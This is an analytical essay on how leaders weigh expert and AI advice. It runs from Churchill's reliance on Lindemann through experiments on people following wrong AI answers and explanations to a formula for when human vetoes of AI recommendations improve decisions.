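Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist, was Winston Churchill's chief scientific adviser during the Second World War. Much of his reputation as a dangerous adviser comes from C. P. Snow, a novelist with scientific training who had helped recruit scientists for the war. Snow told the story in lectures at Harvard and in the book based on them, *Science and Government*. Snow (1960) opened *Godkin Lecture Series at Harvard University; Lecture #1* by claiming that in advanced societies a handful of people make the "cardinal choices" in secret, and that those with the legal power to decide don't fully understand those choices.

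Snow's hero was Henry Tizard, a scientist who championed radar as Britain's main air defence. *Salesmen in Power*, The Spectator's 1961 review of the book, summarises Snow as saying that Lindemann preferred various gadgets, but that before the war his colleagues outnumbered and overruled him. Churchill became prime minister in 1940 and brought Lindemann with him. Tizard soon realised that he had lost his authority, and resigned. The Washington Times (2013) quotes Snow's memory of a normally tough man telling him, "The P.M. and Prof. have decided", as if that settled the matter. In 1942 Lindemann pressed for bombing German cities, despite contrary analysis by Tizard and others.

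Churchill was not a scientist and would send Lindemann requests such as "Prof 10 lines please", and between 1940 and 1945 Lindemann wrote him more than 2,000 short memos, about one a day (Ruane, 2022). According to the catalogue of Lindemann's papers by the Centre for Scientific Archives, these often came with a recommendation, or with a draft order for Churchill to sign and send to the minister responsible. Lindemann could therefore supply the facts, the advice and the wording of the decision.

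Churchill had trusted Lindemann for years, partly because in 1917 Lindemann had worked out how a pilot could escape from a tailspin, learned to fly, and put his own aircraft into one to test the theory. This was brave and good science, but it didn't show that he would be right about bombing or atomic weapons.

The clearest case of Churchill relying too much on Lindemann concerns the atomic bomb. In autumn 1941 President Roosevelt suggested that Britain and the United States develop it together. Lindemann wanted Britain to have its own, and Churchill turned the offer down. Most of the other government scientists thought Lindemann far too optimistic about what Britain could do alone, but Churchill didn't ask them. A year later even Lindemann accepted that Britain needed a joint project. By then the Americans no longer wanted an equal partner, and Britain had to settle for a junior role.

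Historians dispute other parts of Snow's account. Ruane writes that Lindemann backed radar in the 1930s. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow's Appendix Answers Critics*, Snow later conceded that Lindemann might have seen radar's importance from the start, but insisted that Lindemann had nearly wrecked its development by giving priority to his own inventions. Snow also favored Tizard and worked from Tizard's papers, which the family had given him.

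The story about bombing is weaker still. Langworth, who writes in Churchill's defence, points out in *Frederick Lindemann* that the War Cabinet had approved the bombing of cities in February 1942, before Lindemann wrote his memo of 30 March. The memo therefore strengthened the case for an existing policy. Churchill also didn't simply believe what the enthusiasts told him. According to an official history published by the Government of Canada, he thought in mid-March that bombing was "better than doing nothing" but would not be decisive.

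People also argued about the memo. Sinclair, the minister in charge of the air force, called Lindemann's calculations "simple, clear and convincing" in his minute to Churchill (1942), with some conditions about bomber production. Two weeks later, in his minute to Lord Cherwell (1942), Lindemann's title by then, Tizard doubted that the policy could be decisive before mid-1943. Other scientists thought the damage estimates were several times too high. According to Langworth, Churchill then divided the available aircraft between bombing Germany and hunting submarines, which fully satisfied neither side. As Ruane says, Lindemann was still badly wrong about what the bombing would achieve, but on this question Churchill could hear from Lindemann's opponents.

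Lindemann could also be a useful check on other advisers. His statistical analysis showed that British raids in 1941 and 1942 were less than a third as effective as the Air Ministry claimed. The ministry had little reason to discover this, and without a personal adviser Churchill might have kept believing its figures.

Snow replied that Lindemann's position was dangerous whatever his abilities, and that "we must never tolerate a scientific overlord again." A reviewer in The Spectator (1962) answered that nobody can stop a prime minister from having a favorite scientist, but a scientific staff could make sure that he also receives a collective recommendation. The reviewer's remedy fits the history better than Snow's, because Lindemann's advice did the most obvious damage on the atomic offer, where Churchill consulted nobody else.

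### How far an AI adviser resembles a human one

The advisers in these studies were all human, so the conclusions about AI that follow are inferred by analogy. The analogy is better in some respects than in others.

The most attractive difference between an AI and a human adviser is that a leader can question an AI freely. An inexperienced president who asks a basic question in front of his generals shows them that he is out of his depth. He could ask an AI the same question in private, and then ask twenty more. With an AI adviser in place of Franks, Bush could have asked who the lord mayors were, who would protect them, and what would happen if they fled. He could also have asked which questions he was missing. But Callander's point still applies, because a leader who can't tell a good answer from a bad one gains much less from more answers.

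Part of Saunders's monitoring mechanism is also lost when the adviser is an AI. Cheney examined the 1990 plan closely because he would have to present it to a president who knew the subject. A knowledgeable leader gets some of this checking from human advisers without asking. An AI doesn't face the same pressure. It may check its work more thoroughly if told to, but someone has to think of telling it.

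A company can learn much more about an AI's track record than a president can learn about a defense secretary's. Wars are rare, each is different, and the adviser has often left by the time the results are known. A company could give an AI the files from 200 past acquisitions, ask what it would have recommended, and compare its answers with what happened. The test is misleading if the AI already knows how those deals turned out, and the company needs to repeat it when the developer replaces the model. Without such a test, leaders may trust an AI for the wrong reasons, as Churchill may have done with Lindemann. For example, a leader might see that an AI writes excellent software and assume it can also predict whether a rival's customers will stay after a takeover.

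*Career interests* can bias human advisers, who may want promotion or have a department to defend. An AI has no such interests, although its developer has commercial ones. But a career can also keep an adviser careful, since a finance director who recommends a disastrous purchase may lose his job. A human adviser can also resign, and someone as prominent as Powell can embarrass a leader by doing so. That makes him hard to ignore, which is one reason an insecure leader pushes such a person aside. An AI's objection carries no such threat, so a leader can safely invite it, but she can also dismiss it without fear of a resignation.

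Leaders can easily overestimate how many independent rivals are advising them. If the pump maker's finance director, lawyer and head of strategy all support an acquisition after preparing with the same AI, their agreement may be worth little more than one opinion. Schub's diplomats brought different information from the generals because they worked in different organisations and had collected different facts. Three executives who ask one system about the same files may lose that variety without noticing. They may also overlook uncertainty if the AI reports a guess about customers as confidently as a figure from the accounts.

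An AI is also more available than any human adviser. Lindemann's one memo a day was enough to make him the scientist Churchill turned to first. An AI can answer hundreds of questions a day, summarise any document in ten lines, and draft the letter that carries out its own advice. The elder Bush regularly spoke to foreign leaders, some of whom disagreed with him. A busy chief executive who can get an answer in seconds has less reason to spend an afternoon finding people who might disagree with her, even if she never decides to stop consulting them.

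The results from the 2,685 meetings suggest that a hawkish adviser could shift policy gradually without winning every argument, and many of his individual recommendations may have been reasonable. An AI with a slight preference for growth could similarly lead a company to buy more rivals over ten years, even if no single purchase looked like a mistake. Presidents had both hawks and doves in the same administration, but if many companies use the same model, it could push all of them in the same direction.

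Expert advice used to be expensive, so a small company with an inexperienced chief executive often had to manage without much of it. AI gives that chief executive a highly capable adviser, which moves her closer to the combination that Saunders calls "excess risk". She may still decide better than she would alone, and Saunders doesn't claim that inexperienced leaders should avoid experts. But general management skill won't make up for not knowing the business, because Saunders counts only knowledge of the subject itself as experience. The younger Bush presented himself as that kind of general manager, a president with an MBA who picked good people and delegated to them. If Saunders is right, two executives with the same AI could get very different results, and the one who already knew the industry would gain more from being allowed to reject its advice.

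## What people do when they review AI advice

Experimenters can estimate how AI advice changes decisions by asking some people to decide alone and giving others an AI adviser. Historians can seldom make this comparison for a president or prime minister, because they rarely know what the leader would have decided without advisers. Experimenters can also make the AI give wrong advice on purpose, which isn't possible in a survey of executives. However, few of the participants so far have been leaders, and none had months to think.

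### Following wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments at the Wharton School with a total of 1,372 people. Participants answered seven short puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, in a chat window next to each puzzle, or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation in both cases.

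In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the AI. Those with the AI consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. They adopted 92.7% of the right answers it gave them but also 79.8% of the wrong ones, so they could tell good advice from bad only to some extent.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They infer the lack of scrutiny from the answers, so someone who thought hard and was persuaded would also count as having surrendered. The 79.8% also overstates the harm, because many people would have made the same mistake without help. People working alone got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. With the AI available, accuracy rose to 71.0% on puzzles where it was right and fell to 31.5% where it was wrong. The 14-point drop is an average that includes people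 who never opened the chat. If the chat had no effect when unopened, accuracy must have dropped by roughly 27 points when people did consult it.

An AI's mistake is particularly hard to catch when it matches the user's own first guess. If the pump maker's chief executive already expects the rival's sales to grow 8% a year, and the AI wrongly forecasts 8%, nothing in the paper will strike her as odd.

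The AI also made people more confident. Those who worked alone rated their confidence at an average of 65.3 out of 100, while those with the AI averaged 77.0, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, participants rated each answer separately and were about equally confident whether the AI had been right or wrong. The answers they felt surer of were still more often correct, but a chief executive who checks only the recommendations that make her uneasy will miss many of the bad ones.

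In the second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They adopted the AI's wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time did (72.3% against 74.6%), but the time limit reduced overall accuracy. People in a hurry had good reason to ask the AI, but little chance of recovering if its answer was wrong. Under the time limit, people got 32.6% right when they had to solve a puzzle without the AI, while regular users of the AI got 71.3% right when it was right and only 12.1% when it was wrong.

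The third experiment tested whether incentives and feedback would make people more careful. About half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, still less than half, while the other group rejected 20.0%. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones, so they were better at judging the advice, not just more suspicious.

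The design cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. This matters for leaders, who usually have a lot of money at stake but get little feedback. A chief executive may wait five years to find out whether an acquisition was a good idea, and may never find out whether the ones she turned down would have been.

Shaw and Nave also pooled all the cases in which someone consulted the AI and got a wrong answer. People followed the wrong answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and found the right answer 19.7% of the time, and in the remaining 7.1% they rejected it but were still wrong. The time limit roughly doubled that last share, to 13.8%. Rejecting a bad recommendation therefore doesn't always lead to a good decision. People who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow its errors, while those who did well on a short reasoning test or enjoyed effortful thinking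 were less likely to.

### What a written explanation adds

An obvious remedy is to make the AI give its reasons, so that the person can judge them. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested this at MIT Solve, which finds and funds ventures with a social purpose. They took 48 of the 531 entries to its 2024 health equity competition and asked 228 people to decide which should go on to the next round. Of these people, 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, and 156 were students. *AI and the Leadership Mindset* (2026), an article about the research by the coaching company Tandem, incorrectly describes them all as experienced evaluators.

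Each person judged entries in two of three conditions: working alone, seeing GPT-4's verdict on each of five criteria, or seeing both its verdicts and its written reasons. A timer limited them to two and a half minutes per entry. Three of the criteria were factual, such as whether the venture had at least a prototype. The other two were matters of opinion, such as whether the entry deserved an outside reviewer's time. The researchers collected 3,002 decisions. The table shows how often people reached the same verdict as the AI. In the last two columns, people had seen the AI's verdict, so every disagreement is an override.

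| AI's verdict | Agreement without seeing it | Agreement with verdict only | Agreement with verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The AI's verdict alone changed many decisions. Adding reasons made no significant difference when the AI passed an entry or rejected it on factual grounds. When the AI rejected an entry as a matter of opinion, adding reasons lowered the override rate from 56% to 44%. Experts and students responded to the reasons in much the same way.

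It makes sense that the AI's reasons mattered most where people could not check them. If the stated reason is that a venture has no prototype, a screener can look for one in the application. But she has only her own opinion to weigh against a fluent argument that the entry isn't worth a reviewer's time. Lane and colleagues point out that GPT-4 generates such an argument by the same process that produces the verdict. The argument is a plausible case for the decision, but it may not describe how the model reached it.

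The researchers also tracked mouse clicks in three of the four groups. Among people who saw written reasons for a factual rejection, those who clicked more were more likely to override the rejection. This result doesn't establish that more reading leads to more overrides. A closer look may have revealed the AI's mistakes, or people who already disagreed may have looked for evidence to support their view.

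Agreeing more with the AI helps if the AI is right. Lane and colleagues tested this by comparing people's choices with separate judges' ratings of the same entries. According to those ratings, people who saw only the AI's verdict chose better entries than people who worked alone or people who saw its reasons. In a later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) warn that written explanations may lead people to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* likewise reports that, in the newest version of the research, the verdict alone improved decisions, while the explanation made people more likely to follow the AI without making them more accurate.

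APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently* reports that evaluators followed the AI in rejecting entries that independent experts had found promising, and in approving some that the experts had found weak. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the benchmark came from four experts. Their opinion is a reasonable standard for a first screening, but nobody yet knows which of these ventures will improve health.

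Part of the disagreement was about how strict to be. MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the entries, so the researchers told GPT-4 to reject any that did not clearly meet the criterion, and it rejected 28 of the 48. People working alone passed 68% of the entries they saw. Screeners said in interviews that people often give an entry the benefit of the doubt when there is no clear reason to reject it. MIT Solve sets the policy on strictness, so a screener who overrides a strict verdict may be disputing that policy. A well-written rejection can hide this by presenting the organisation's strictness as a fault in the venture. The same problem could arise at a company that tells its AI to look only for acquisitions returning at least 15%. The AI's memo would describe a 14% deal as weak, and the chief executive might forget that she or her predecessor had chosen the threshold.

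MIT Solve has since used an AI screening tool, and its *Did AI Get It Right?* reports that human screeners usually rejected entries that the tool marked for a closer look. The tool may be good at spotting doubtful entries, but the mark itself may also have made the screeners doubtful, and the rejection rate cannot separate the two explanations.

### When reasons provoke a veto

Explanations sometimes make people less compliant. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and saw an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When an explanation revealed that the AI had marked down borrowers for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, even though following it would have been more profitable. These explanations led to overrides because they exposed something that participants objected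 to and could recognise immediately. An explanation that GPT-4 writes to justify a verdict is unlikely to expose anything like that.

However, when their own bonuses depended on repayment, Chan's participants asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. This looks like wilful ignorance, because they avoided explanations less when these were purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden. If a company makes explanations optional, people may skip the ones most likely to lead to a veto.

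A subtler possibility is that people are drawn to an argument because it starts from what they care about. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and then gave them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for the children. Three AI advisers answered each one. For someone who put family first, they might argue as follows:

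- Keep the time with your children, because being there is how you care for them.
- Keep the time, because saying no now leaves you free for a bigger offer later.
- Take the promotion, because the extra money is how you will care for them.

When asked which adviser they would consult about a similar decision, people most often chose the one that shared their reasons but recommended against the option their values seemed to favour. That adviser received 40% of the choices, compared with 31% for the one that matched both their reasons and their likely decision, and 29% for the one that matched only the decision. This preference for an adviser that disagreed with them is different from a preference for flattery.

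People might accept wrong advice partly because it appeals to concerns they already have. Suppose a pump maker's chief executive cares about the founder's promise to keep a plant open. An AI with this information could present closing the plant as the best way to honour the spirit of the promise, because the savings would protect jobs at three others. She would recognise her own concern in the argument and might conclude too quickly that the AI had given it proper weight.

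Park and colleagues did not test that last step. Their dilemmas had no right answers, and they asked people which adviser they wanted to consult, not whether they would follow its recommendation. Some participants may reasonably have wanted only to hear the best case for the other side. The preference also disappeared when people chose advisers for new tasks without seeing the advisers' answers first. Participants were warier when the AI had a larger role. They declined to consult any of the three advisers in 12% of cases, and to let any of them act on their behalf in 38%.

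### Calling the AI an employee

People can also review the same work differently depending on who they are told produced it. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in finance and human resources. Of these, 23% worked at organisations that already listed AI agents on their organisation or workflow charts. About a week later, 813 of the 1,261 respondents completed an experiment and passed an attention check. They had 20 minutes to find the errors in up to five documents, which were budgets for those in finance and job descriptions for those in human resources.

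Managers in the same field reviewed the same documents but read different introductions to them. Some read that they had produced the drafts with an AI tool. Others read that the author was an employee who reported to them, either an AI named ALEX-3 or a human named Alex. The researchers scored each review on how many of the errors the manager caught and how many of the passages the manager flagged were wrong.

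Across all 813 managers, the label made no significant difference. But among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their organisation chart, the ALEX-3 group scored 37 out of 100 and the AI tool group scored 44, so the ALEX-3 score was about 16% lower. The label had little effect among the other managers. Wiles and colleagues expected this, because "AI employee" means little to a manager who has never worked with one.

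The same managers were also more willing to pass the work on. They could ask for an additional review, which earned them money if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and cost them money if they had caught most of them. Half of the tool group asked for one, and the ALEX-3 label raised this share by 22 percentage points. When asked who was accountable for the documents, managers who had read about ALEX-3 assigned about 9 points less of the responsibility to themselves and about 8 points more to the AI. One manager told the researchers about an AI agent called Kevin. According to Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, when something goes wrong where Kevin is used, the response is "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?", even though an AI agent can't lose its job over a mistake.

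Someone who has checked less carefully is sensible to ask for a second opinion, but it helps less if the second reviewer sees the same label and also checks less carefully. The score did not drop similarly with the human Alex, so these managers were not simply less careful with a subordinate's work.

The effect could turn out smaller when someone repeats the experiment, because it was found in a small subgroup. If 23% of the people who finished the experiment came from organisations with AI on the chart, the subgroup had fewer than 200 managers, divided among three groups. The introductions also differed in more than the label. The finance managers in the tool group read that they had drafted the budgets themselves, with a tool they had only recently started using, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. People may check their own work with a new tool more carefully than an established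 colleague's work, regardless of the label.

Organisations with AI on the chart may also differ in other ways. They were more often large, and their managers used AI more. But Wiles and colleagues checked company size, industry and managers' AI use, and none of these produced the same pattern. Nobody has tested the labels that matter most at the top of a company. A board that gives an AI an observer's seat, as IHC and MGX have done, gives it a title as well as a task, and directors might check its papers less carefully than they would check the same analysis presented as a program's output.

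### Executives and the advice they reject

Experiments with senior executives are rarer. *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes one with 140 senior executives in the United States. Each read that an AI system had recommended the same hypothetical investment in a new technology, then said how likely they would be to invest and how much. Given the same advice, executives with some decision-making styles would have invested up to 18% more than those with others.

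The article sorts executives into three types. *Sceptics* want to understand every detail and keep control, so they tend not to follow the AI. *Interactors* treat the AI as one source among several. *Delegators* largely hand the decision over to it, and the executives happiest to do this were those who normally put decisions off. Delegators do this partly to protect themselves if the decision goes badly, which fits the managers who put more of the responsibility on ALEX-3.

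These results can't show which executives were right, because the investment was imaginary and had no outcome. And since everyone received the AI's recommendation, some of the 18% may reflect differences in how boldly people invest anyway. The study does suggest that an average override rate can hide large differences between people. A company with ten sceptics and ten delegators might look well balanced even if nobody was judging the advice on its merits.

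A second experiment with executives used forecasts that could be checked against the actual outcome. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders described it in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025. More than 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then discussed the question with peers while others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone forecast again. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their forecasts turned out worse than those of the people who had talked to each other. A single share is a narrow test of accuracy, because how well the more optimistic group does depends on how the price happens to move. The rise in confidence is more informative, especially as Shaw and Nave also found it with puzzles.

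The MIT Sloan sceptics may be making the opposite mistake, *underreliance*, which attracts less attention than overreliance but appears in the same experiments. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, when people with unlimited time asked the AI for help and received the right answer, they failed to give it about 20% of the time. With the 30-second limit, this rose to about 33%, although some of them may have run out of time.

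People can also rely too little on an AI by not asking it. In that experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the AI once or not at all. Those of them with unlimited time got 51.5% of the puzzles right. Regular users got 80.0% right when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same whatever the AI's overall accuracy, regular users would do better than the first group once the AI was right more than about 52% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 74%. The comparison is rough because participants chose how often to use the AI, and the two groups may differ in other ways. But it shows how people who miss most of an adviser's errors can still do much better than people who ignore it.

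Chan found that participants made a related mistake by undervaluing the AI's explanations, even when these complemented what they privately knew and would have made their decisions more accurate. The lenders he studied who overrode a biased prediction knowingly gave up profit to avoid treating borrowers unfairly, so they were not underrelying on the AI in this sense.

### From puzzles to strategy

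Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents Shaw and Nave's findings as important for anyone who manages people. Shaw and Nave are more careful, and note that their puzzles test one specific form of reasoning in a single session. Several features of the experiments make the percentages a poor guide to what a chief executive would do.

The most important difference is how often the AI was wrong. Shaw and Nave made it fail on about half of the puzzles, whereas an AI adviser in late 2026 would get nearly all of them right. Their 79.8% is the share of the AI's errors that people followed when they asked it for help, not the share of all decisions that went wrong. If an adviser errs in 2% of its recommendations and a principal misses four-fifths of those errors, she will approve a bad recommendation 1.6% of the time. That rate might be acceptable for office leases but ruinous for acquisitions,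 where errors do more damage. People may also catch an even smaller share of errors when they are that rare, for the reasons described in the economic models of effort.

A puzzle is also much easier to check than a strategy. Anyone can check the answer by adding 5 cents to $1.05, but most people who received a wrong answer still didn't catch it. A chief executive has no similar way to check whether a rival's customers will stay after a takeover. In this respect, the experiments probably overstate how well people would catch errors in a boardroom.

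Other differences favour the chief executive. She has weeks instead of minutes, a finance director and lawyers who can look for problems, and a career that depends on the result. She may also know the industry. The experts in MIT Solve followed the AI's reasons as readily as the students did, but with two and a half minutes per entry, they had little opportunity to use what they knew. We therefore can't conclude from their results that industry knowledge would not protect her.

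A chief executive can also question the AI, unlike MIT Solve's screeners, who saw a fixed verdict and fixed reasons. Asking more questions might reveal a weak argument or give a fluent system more chances to persuade her. In the Krafton case, Kim kept asking until he had a plan he liked.

The finding about explanations is probably the most relevant to strategy. Most of what boards argue about is closer to MIT Solve's matters of opinion than to its factual criteria. Directors can verify a rival's debts, but they have to judge whether it is a good fit, and written reasons swayed people most on judgments of that kind. The rise in confidence may well carry over to leaders, because they get even less feedback to correct it than the people solving puzzles did.

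In a more realistic test, researchers would give experienced directors the documents from real acquisitions whose results are known, with the names removed. They would plant a serious error in some of the AI's recommendations and give the directors a week to work in groups. The test would be expensive, and the directors would have to be unfamiliar with the deals. But it would measure how often boards catch bad recommendations and how often they reject good ones, under conditions close to normal working conditions.

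## When overruling the AI improves the decision

People who miss most of an adviser's errors can still decide better with its help than alone, but they might do better still by accepting everything it recommends. Whether overruling the adviser improves their decisions depends on how many bad recommendations they reject and how many good ones.

### Good vetoes and needless ones

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for when overruling the AI improves the decision. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure how well people can tell a signal from noise. Here the signal is good advice.

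Suppose the pump maker's chief executive studies a possible acquisition and writes down whether she would buy. This is her *first judgment*. She then sees the AI's recommendation and makes the final decision. Four quantities matter:

- H is human accuracy, the probability that her first judgment is right.
- A is AI accuracy, the probability that the AI's recommendation is right.
- r is the rate of accepting right advice, or how often she switches to the AI's answer when it is right and she began wrong.
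- w is the rate of accepting wrong advice, or how often she switches when the AI is wrong and she began right.

The formula assumes that she never changes her mind when the AI agrees with her, and that her errors are independent of the AI's. Her final decision is right if both were right from the start, if she was right and kept her answer against wrong advice, or if she was wrong and accepted right advice. The joint accuracy is therefore

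HA + H(1 − A)(1 − w) + (1 − H)Ar.

If she had no veto, the accuracy would simply be A. Her veto changes the result in only two situations. A good veto rejects wrong advice, which happens with probability H(1 − A)(1 − w). A needless veto rejects right advice, which happens with probability (1 − H)A(1 − r). So the pair beats the AI alone when

H(1 − A)(1 − w) > (1 − H)A(1 − r).

Suppose a decision-maker's first judgment is right 70% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. When she starts out wrong and the AI is right, she accepts its advice 80% of the time. When she starts out right and the AI is wrong, she accepts its advice 40% of the time. Over 1,000 decisions, an AI that is right 90% of the time gives wrong advice on 100. She starts out right on 70 of those and rejects the bad advice on 42. The AI gives right advice on the other 900. She starts out wrong on 270 of those and rejects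 the good advice on 54. Overruling the AI therefore corrects 42 decisions and spoils 54, so the company gets 888 right instead of the 900 it would get by always following the AI.

| AI accuracy | Good vetoes per 1,000 decisions | Needless vetoes per 1,000 decisions | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 84 | 48 | 83.6% |
| 90% | 42 | 54 | 88.8% |
| 95% | 21 | 57 | 91.4% |

The veto helps only with the AI that is right 80% of the time. With these rates, it stops helping once the AI is right 87.5% of the time. Only the AI changes from row to row, while her diligence and stubbornness stay the same. She still does much better than she would alone, when she would be right 70% of the time.

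We can rearrange the condition to see how well she has to tell good advice from bad:

(1 − w)/(1 − r) > [A/(1 − A)] ÷ [H/(1 − H)].

The left side is the rate at which she rejects wrong advice divided by the rate at which she rejects right advice, counting only advice that conflicts with her first judgment. The right side is the AI's odds of being right divided by hers. If she and the AI are equally accurate, any ratio above 1 is enough. In the example, she rejects wrong advice 60% of the time and right advice 20% of the time, a ratio of 3. That is enough with the 80% AI, where she needs 1.7, but not with the 90% AI, where she needs 3.9, or the 95% AI, where she needs 8.1. With a 99% AI she would need 42.

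Real people seem to fall short of a ratio of 3. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI contradicted people's own judgment, they rejected its wrong answers 80% of the time and its right ones 66% of the time, a ratio of about 1.2. By the formula, someone with those rates who is right 70% of the time would improve on an AI only if the AI was right less than about 74% of the time.

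These people resisted the AI's advice too much, whereas Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers followed it too readily. Both groups had trouble telling right advice from wrong, and changing how much they trusted the AI overall would not have fixed that.

### When the errors overlap

The formula overstates the benefit of the veto if the principal and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the chief executive is still right 70% of the time overall, but on only 40% of the cases the AI gets wrong. With the AI that is right 80% of the time, her good vetoes fall from 84 to 48 per 1,000 cases and her needless ones from 48 to 36, so the gain from her veto shrinks from 3.6 percentage points to 1.2.

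Combining human and AI answers stops helping when their errors are too correlated. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) derives a threshold for this correlation. Above it, in the paper's model, no method of combining the two answers and each party's confidence can beat the better of the two. The paper gives the example of two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time. Combining their answers probably won't help if they trained at the same institution and share its habits, but it could if their expertise differs. The result doesn't cover discussions in which the two reach an answer that neither had before.

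*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds that people may count the same evidence twice. For example, a doctor may adjust the AI's conclusion for a test result without realising that the AI has already used it. When the human's and the AI's information overlap heavily, the best arrangement in the paper's model switches directly from the human deciding alone to the AI deciding alone as the AI improves, and having the AI advise the human is never the best option.

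A chief executive who forms her first judgment from the AI's summary of the files makes herself rely on much of the same information as the AI. Her veto is worth more if she knows something that isn't in the files, such as what the rival's largest customer told her over dinner.

### When some mistakes cost more

So far every mistake has counted the same. With the 90%-accurate AI, her veto prevents 42 bad decisions and causes 54 needless overrides. If following bad advice does harm L and a needless override does harm K, the veto reduces total harm when 42L is greater than 54K, or when L is more than about 1.3 times K. That threshold rises to 2.7 times K with a 95%-accurate AI and 14 times K with a 99%-accurate AI.

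For acquisitions, a ratio above 1.3 is easy to imagine. If a bad purchase loses $50 million and turning down a good one forgoes $10 million, the ratio is 5. Her veto over proposed purchases then improves the expected financial result until about 97% of the AI's recommendations to buy are correct.

But the same costs argue against letting her overrule the AI when it advises her not to buy. A needless override now means a bad purchase, which costs $50 million, while following bad advice means missing a good one, which costs $10 million. If she accepts advice at the same rates as before, letting her overrule the AI loses money on average once it is right more than about 58% of the time. On accuracy alone, the company should let her block purchases the AI recommends but not make purchases it advises against. This holds only when wrongly acting does more harm than wrongly doing nothing, and often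 the reverse is true. For example, a minister who wrongly vetoes an evacuation before a flood does more harm than one who orders an unnecessary evacuation.

The harm from needless overrides is also easy to overlook, because a chief executive seldom learns how the purchases she turned down would have done. She will overrate her vetoes if she judges them only by the disasters they prevented.

### What experiments have found

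*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When the humans were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than the humans alone, and when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

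One set of experiments used the same setup for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the formula predicts much of the pattern without assuming it. When the human is more likely than the AI to be right, even someone who can't tell good advice from bad will make more good vetoes than needless ones.

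The AI systems in those experiments are now old, and most were narrow classifiers, but later studies have mostly found the same pattern. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) proved a version of the condition that doesn't assume independent errors. If the human always keeps an answer that she and the AI share, the pair beats the AI exactly when good vetoes outnumber needless ones. They counted both kinds of veto in seven medical studies, five of which used a simulated AI. In each study, doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision.

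| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Doctors with AI | Good vetoes | Needless vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
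| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

The doctors' vetoes improved on the AI in only three studies, and in each of those the doctors were at least slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with. In the other four, the vetoes didn't improve on the AI because doctors who began with the wrong diagnosis rejected 59–84% of the AI's correct ones. Doctors who began with the right diagnosis still rejected 85–91% of the AI's wrong ones, which doesn't fit well with Campagner and colleagues' description of these four studies as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

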